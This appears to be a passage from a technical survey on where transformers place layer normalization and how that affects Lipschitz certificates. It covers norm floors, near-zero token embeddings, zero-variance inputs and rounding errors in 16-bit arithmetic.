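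Making the shortcut 24 times stronger has almost the same effect as making each sublayer 24 times weaker, which would also help a pre-norm stack. With sublayer contributions of 0.1/24 and a starting RMS of 1, the pre-norm stack's bound would be 1.11 before the final normalization.

Trochelmann and colleagues show that scaling the shortcut up and scaling the sublayer down are exactly equivalent if ε = 0. With ε > 0 they differ, because multiplying a vector by 24 before the division has the same effect as dividing ε by 24² = 576. Without a floor, KEEL's bound per sublayer in the example is 316 × (24 + 0.1 × 316), or about 17,600, compared with about 730 if the sublayer is scaled down by 24 instead. Scaling the sublayer down is therefore the better choice when a certificate has to rely on ε.

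KiteNorm, the method of Trochelmann and colleagues, scales the sublayer down by the number of sublayers. It also adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the variance of a sum exceeds 1. This penalty keeps the sums from growing, but it is zero for small variances, so only the scaling can keep the sums away from the origin.

These designs have made post-norm competitive again, at least in some experiments. Chen and Wei trained KEEL with more than 1,000 sublayers and report better results than pre-norm at every depth they tested. Trochelmann and colleagues compared methods by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. In the best of three runs, perplexity was 24.8 for ordinary post-norm, 20.3 for KEEL, 20.2 for a GPT-2-style pre-norm model, and 19.1 for KiteNorm. KEEL did not beat pre-norm in this comparison, so the ranking probably depends on depth and the training setup.

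### Normalizing the output of a sublayer

Some models normalize what a sublayer produces before adding it to the stream. Peri-norm, also known as sandwich norm, normalizes both the input and the output:

x + N(f(N(x))).

The output normalization limits the RMS of each contribution to at most max|γᵢ| + max|βᵢ|, whatever the weights inside f. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* uses this to prove that the residual stream can grow at most linearly with depth. For pre-norm models trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the paper's bound on this growth is exponential in depth.

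A pre-norm floor also needs a limit on the contributions, which here can be read directly from the gains but may be large. With output gains of 1, each sublayer can reduce the stream's RMS by up to 1, so a stack of 24 sublayers needs a starting RMS above 23 to keep a floor at the last one. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that starts training with output gains of 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. With L = 24 and two sublayers per layer, the gain would be about 0.2, and the 48 sublayers would need a starting RMS above 9.6. Training changes the gains, so a certificate has to use their final values.

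The output normalization is also steep when f(N(x)) is near zero, because it divides by that vector's size, and no shortcut keeps the vector away from zero. For example, an attention head that gives equal weight to two opposite value vectors outputs exactly zero. If only ε limits the slope of each normalization, a peri-norm sublayer whose f has Lipschitz constant 0.1 has a bound of 1 + 316 × 0.1 × 316, or about 10,000. For 24 sublayers the product is about 10⁹⁶, far larger than for either pre-norm or post-norm.

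Output normalization amplifies a weak sublayer even when the sublayer's output is not close to zero. If f produces vectors with RMS 0.05, the normalization scales them up to RMS 1 and multiplies small changes perpendicular to them by 20. A certificate for a peri-norm model therefore needs lower bounds on the RMS of the residual stream and of every sublayer's output.

Other models normalize only each sublayer's output, x + N(f(x)). The residual stream itself is then never normalized, except in a final normalization, so small vectors in the stream don't directly increase sensitivity before that point. But attention receives the stream unnormalized. With a starting RMS of 1 and output gains of 1, the RMS can reach 24 before the last of 24 sublayers, which would make the B² in the constant for ordinary attention 576 instead of 1.

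### Placements in recent open models

Pre-norm is still the usual choice. Chen and Wei name GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA as examples, and *LayerRoPE* (2026), which examines the learned gains of 16 pretrained models, also lists Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5. Gemma 2 and GLM-4 9B normalize both the input and the output of each sublayer. Gemma 3 does the same, according to *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, 2025).

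True post-norm has become rare, but some networks still use it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies the chess network Leela, which uses post-norm with DeepNorm scaling.

| Placement | One sublayer | Vectors that need a floor | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | x + f(N(x)) | residual stream | LLaMA-2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 |
| Peri-norm | x + N(f(N(x))) | residual stream and sublayer output | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, GLM-4 9B, Arcee Trinity Large |
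| Output only | x + N(f(x)) | sublayer output | OLMo 2 |
| Post-norm | N(x + f(x)) | sum | original transformer |
| Post-norm, scaled shortcut | N(αx + f(x)) | scaled sum | Leela |

The names can be misleading. *LayerRoPE* calls OLMo 2 a post-norm model, and Raschka calls it a flavor of post-norm but notes that the normalization sits inside the residual branch. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* lists the same model under peri-norm. In the formula Raschka describes, OLMo 2 never normalizes the sum, so it does not renew a floor for the residual stream as the original transformer does, and the post-norm bound cannot be used to certify it.

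OLMo 2 also normalizes the queries and keys inside attention. This limits the attention scores even when the stream is large, but it adds another division, whose output is sensitive to small changes in a query or key that is itself small. Raschka notes that the published comparison changed the normalization placement and added this step at the same time, so it can't separate their effects on training stability.

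## Whether activations come near the origin in practice

A norm floor helps only if the vectors that reach the layer really stay above it. For a given model, layer and set of inputs, there is some smallest RMS that any input can produce, and researchers can approach it in three ways. They can run the model on data and record the smallest value. They can search for inputs that make the RMS as small as possible, for instance by gradient descent. Or they can prove that no input in the set falls below some value. If the search starts from the data, the results always come in this order:

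proved floor ≤ true minimum ≤ smallest found by search ≤ smallest seen on data

Suppose the true minimum is 0.2. The smallest value in the data might be 0.8, a search might find 0.3, and a proof might guarantee a lower bound of 0.1. With a negligible ε, these values give Lipschitz constants of 1.25, 3.3 and 10, while the layer's sensitivity at the true minimum is 5. Only the constant from the proof is at least 5, so only a proof supports a certificate.

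A search that finds a single input with RMS 0.3 disproves an assumed floor of 0.5, no matter how many samples supported it. If the search finds nothing below 0.5, the floor is still unproven, because the search may have missed inputs with a lower RMS.

### Measurements on ordinary text

The measurements in *ModHiFi* are of the first kind. The smallest activation norms on 100 Alpaca samples ranged from 0.2 to 60 across the layers of several models and tended to rise with depth. The paper concludes that activations stay well away from zero and that 1/r is at most 5.

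These lengths are Euclidean, so they must be converted to RMS before they can be compared with √ε. For a vector of 4,096 entries, a length of 0.2 is an RMS of 0.0031, almost exactly √ε for ε = 10⁻⁵. If 0.2 is the minimum length, the Lipschitz constant is 225, compared with 316 with no minimum. With the same minimum and 768 entries, it is 127. A minimum length of 60 with 4,096 entries gives a constant of 1.07. The data therefore suggest a comfortable margin in some layers and almost none in others.

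The rise with depth is expected in a pre-norm model, because the vectors that sublayers add to the residual stream rarely cancel if they point in unrelated directions. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives linear growth of the output with depth. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) bound the growth of the variance between linear and exponential, and observed the variance rise markedly across the layers of a 130-million-parameter LLaMA model after 10,000 training steps. Exponential growth is only their upper bound, although they describe the growth as exponential in the abstract. In their formula, each layer multiplies the variance σ² by about 1 + 1/σ, which adds about σ to it. The standard deviation then grows by a roughly constant amount per layer, so the variance grows quadratically with depth.

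Growth of this kind would soon carry the stream away from the origin. For example, suppose a token starts with RMS 0.016 and each sublayer adds an unrelated vector with RMS 0.1. The stream's RMS is 0.10 after one sublayer and 0.69 after 48. The factor by which the next normalization scales small changes perpendicular to x falls from 62 at the start to 9.9 after one sublayer and 1.4 after 48.

But these results describe typical vectors, whereas a floor depends on the smallest one. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) finds that the variance at the last layer, averaged over tokens, is higher in deeper models. If 999 tokens have variance 4 and one has variance 0, the average is still 3.996.

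The theory by Sun and colleagues also assumes that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed, which practically rules out cancellation. For two random vectors with 4,096 entries and equal norms, the chance that their sum has less than half that norm is below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. If a small vector does occur, the weights or an attacker will have produced it, and the assumption leaves out both.

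Sun and colleagues also measured how much the stream's direction changes between layers, using 256,000 tokens of web text. In LLaMA2-13B, the direction hardly changed over the last third of the network. This suggests that late sublayers add little that is new, but the measurement would not detect a sublayer that shortens the stream by subtracting a fraction of it, because the direction would stay the same.

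Norms do not always grow with depth. Guo and colleagues recorded norms in networks made only of feed-forward layers and found that, with residual connections and layer normalization, the inputs to the linear layers had nearly the same norm at every depth. Sun and colleagues slow the growth in transformers by dividing the normalization's output in layer l by √l. This divides the layer's own constant in a certificate by √l, but it also keeps the stream smaller, which has the opposite effect on the certificate.

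### Token vectors near zero

The growth of activations with depth doesn't keep the first normalization layer's input away from the origin. A language model stores one vector per vocabulary token in an embedding table. In a pre-norm model that adds no position vectors to these, the first normalization layer receives a row of the table unchanged.

Training can make these rows very small. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that standard weight decay, which multiplies every parameter by slightly less than 1 at each step, shrank the embeddings too far, and that gradients grew as the embeddings shrank. Turning off weight decay for the embeddings stabilized their norms and lowered a score for sudden spikes in training from 0.16 to 0.092.

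Embeddings of tokens that never occur in the training text shrink the most, because no gradient counteracts the weight decay. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched the embedding tables of 291 open-weight model repositories for rows with a Euclidean norm below 10⁻⁶, counting only tokens that real text can produce. They found such rows in 67 repositories, including those of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMoE-1B-7B. All 67 were among the 190 models that use separate tables for input and output. The 101 models that share one table had none, because the output side of a shared table updates every row at every step.

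A sample of training data can miss tokens whose embeddings are close to the origin. OLMoE's embedding table contains 251 near-zero rows, 250 of them with norms of about 3 × 10⁻¹², but none of those tokens appeared when Liu and colleagues counted tokens in a 364-million-token sample of the model's training data. Every token in the sample had an embedding norm between 0.11 and 0.60, so using the sample's minimum as a lower bound for the whole table would give a value about 30 billion times too high.

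These tokens can occur in ordinary text in some languages. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, they include pieces of Telugu and Basque words, and when Liu and colleagues trained the model further on Telugu text, the tokens disrupted about 20% of the training steps. The English instructions in Alpaca would be unlikely to reveal them.

Even OLMoE's ordinary tokens have a small RMS. With 2,048 entries, their norms of 0.11 to 0.60 correspond to an RMS of 0.0024 to 0.013, over which the factor across x falls from 251 to 73 for ε = 10⁻⁵. These factors are large partly because the vectors are small. Reasonable changes to small vectors are also small, and a 1% change to a vector with RMS 0.013 still changes the output by only about 1%. But a change that is tiny for an ordinary token can be billions of times the length of a near-zero token.

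A theorem that requires only a positive lower bound on the norm, like that of Cheng and colleagues, would still formally apply at a norm of 3 × 10⁻¹². But with 2,048 entries and gains of 1, their constant would be about 3 × 10¹³, far larger than the bound of 316 from ε.

### What a near-zero token does to the rest of the network

In most transformers, a token vector near the origin causes problems only in the first layer. Attention gives some weight to earlier tokens even if the current vector is zero, so it adds a vector of ordinary size, and the input to the next normalization is no longer near the origin. Liu and colleagues shrank the embedding of one token in the middle of a text and measured the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest entry of the gradient stayed between 56 and 98 even when the embedding's norm fell to 10⁻³⁰.

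The first position in a text has no earlier tokens to draw on, so its vector stays small from layer to layer unless the model adds a special starting token. When the vector stays small, the gradient in a transformer grows in inverse proportion to the embedding's norm.

The same happens at every position in models that replace attention with gated recurrences, which carry a summary of the earlier text from token to token. Many of these models multiply the summary by a function of the current token's vector that is zero when the vector is zero. When the vector is near zero, this multiplication therefore suppresses the context that would have restored its size, and each successive normalization multiplies the gradient by up to 316 or 1,000, depending on ε.

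| Model | How context reaches the token | Largest gradient entry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | attention in the first layer | 98 |
| Falcon-H1-1.5B | attention and recurrence side by side | 3.5 × 10⁶ |
| Jamba-Reasoning-3B | 7 gated blocks, then attention | 2.8 × 10¹² |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | gated blocks only | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 7 gated blocks before the first attention layer | 4.5 × 10³⁴ |

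To check the cause, Liu and colleagues held Nemotron's first gate open for one of the model's near-zero tokens. The norm after the first layer rose from 2 × 10⁻³² to 0.61, and the gradient fell from 2 × 10³⁵ to 6.7.

A Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the gradient norm at every point in the set, so any valid Lipschitz bound on the loss of the unmodified Nemotron that covers this token must exceed 10³⁵. The enormous product of worst-case constants reflects real behaviour here, and better proof methods would not remove it.

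### Zero variance in image models

Qi and colleagues attribute unstable training in image transformers to vectors with equal entries. They write that a single layer normalization can destabilize training when there is no warmup, because such a vector has zero variance, which makes the entries of the Jacobian infinite.

The evidence comes from training versions of LipsFormer on ImageNet for 100 epochs without warmup. The version with standard layer normalization did not converge. The version with CenterNorm, which leaves out the division, reached 81.6% accuracy, and the version without any normalization reached 80.3%.

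This fits their explanation but doesn't test it, because they report no standard deviations from the failed run. Their formula also omits ε, which would keep the Jacobian finite. LipsFormer normalizes after the residual sum, and that placement is hard to train for other reasons too, including sums that are too large. Luo and colleagues repeat the zero-variance argument in their review without adding measurements.

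If a model applies layer normalization directly to the pixels of each image patch, a patch of clear sky can have a standard deviation of exactly 0. If half the pixels in a gray patch are one brightness level (1/255) above the rest, the difference is barely visible and the standard deviation is 0.002. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the layer turns this patch into a vector with RMS 0.53, about half the usual value of 1.

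Most designs multiply the pixels by a matrix and add a bias or a position vector before the first normalization. A uniform patch therefore usually reaches the normalization with unequal entries, and whether the normalization is highly sensitive there depends on the learned weights. The same is true of padding, unless the model stores its padding token as a vector of zeros and adds nothing to it, in which case the first normalization receives exactly zero. A certificate can leave that position out if attention masks it.

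### Rounding errors when epsilon dominates

Computers add small perturbations of their own by rounding. Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, studies how rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic build up through a transformer. For layer normalization, the bound on the error is proportional to

‖x‖ · (ε + 2σ²)/(σ² + ε)^(3/2).

The fraction is close to 1/√ε when σ is near 0 and close to 2/σ when σ is large, much like the slope of the division. The bound multiplies this fraction by the length of x before centering, so it is largest for long vectors whose entries are almost equal.

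In bfloat16, numbers near 100 are 0.5 apart, so all four entries of the earlier example (100, 100, 100, 100.004) round to 100. Layer normalization then returns zeros instead of (−0.277, −0.277, −0.277, 0.832). Low precision can thus create zero-variance vectors that would not exist in exact arithmetic, and a certificate for a model that runs in 16 bits has to allow for this.

To detect layers where ε dominates the divisor, Baek uses the indicator (σ²/ε)·d·u, where u is the machine precision, and treats values below 1 as a warning. The standard deviation that triggers a warning depends heavily on the number format. If u is the gap between 1 and the next larger number, then for GPT-2, with d = 768 entries and ε = 10⁻⁵, the indicator flags standard deviations below 0.0013 in bfloat16 and below 0.0037 in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format. In 32-bit arithmetic it would flag anything below 0.33,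 even though ε changes the divisor by only about 0.005% at that value, so a warning does not always mean that the vector is near the origin.

The first experiments on GPT-2 tested whether a risk score built from such quantities predicts the final layer's error relative to a 32-bit run. Over 18 runs on Wikipedia text, the correlation between the score and the error averaged 0.37. It fell to 0.21 when the score left out how later layers amplify an error.

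A second experiment raised ε in selected layers during training. Three selection rules each made 24 changes over 256 monitored steps. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

| Rule for choosing layers | Times the error became large | Final error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.67 | 0.128% | 0.85% |
| Highest total risk | 10.67 | 0.122% | 0.57% |
| High risk, mainly from normalization, indicator below 1 | 10.67 | 0.124% | 0.31% |

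Baek's rule, in the last row, cut the largest error most but did not give the smallest final error. Both errors were lower than when ε was raised in every layer. These results support the idea that normalization causes some of the worst rounding errors. But they are errors and correlations, not standard deviations, so they don't show how close GPT-2's activations come to the origin.

### A test for a given model

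Nobody appears to have published a search for inputs that minimize the norm at a normalization layer. Such a search, together with a proof, could settle whether activations come near the origin in a particular model.

The first step is to list every division in the network, including any inside attention, with its ε and the inputs the certificate should cover.

For unaltered text, the first normalization in a language model has a finite list of possible inputs, so checking them all finds the smallest. If the model adds no position vectors, the smallest row of the embedding table gives the exact minimum over all texts. GPT-2 adds one of 1,024 position vectors to one of 50,257 token vectors, so a computer can easily check all of the roughly 51 million sums. If the certificate also covers changes to these vectors with RMS up to δ, subtracting δ from the minimum gives a proven lower bound.

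Deeper layers depend on the whole text, so they need all three measurements. The data should include rare scripts, code, chat markers, repeated tokens and texts without a starting token, and the report should give the minimum for each layer rather than the average. An identity in *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (2026) allows a quick check from the output alone. Before the gain, the mean square of RMSNorm's output is s²/(s² + ε), so a value below one half means that s is below √ε. When s is large, the mean square is too close to 1 to give an accurate estimate of s, so it is better to record s itself, in 32-bit arithmetic.

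The search then minimizes s², or σ² for layer normalization, at each layer, starting from the smallest vectors in the data and from many random inputs. If the certificate allows small changes to the embeddings, gradient descent can adjust them directly within the allowed set. For actual text, the search has to swap whole tokens. There is no reason to expect the search to fail, because bringing one vector of 4,096 entries to zero imposes 4,096 conditions, while the embeddings of a 100-token text contain 409,600 adjustable numbers.

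The last step is to prove a floor for the same set, either by subtracting the largest possible movement from a known norm or by using a verifier, and compare it with the search result. If the search reaches 0.3 and the proof guarantees 0.2, the constant based on the true floor lies between 3.3 and 5, which is precise enough for most purposes. If the search reaches 0.3 but the proof guarantees only 0, the question remains open for that layer. If the search finds a vector with an RMS near √ε, no useful floor can be proved for that set of inputs.
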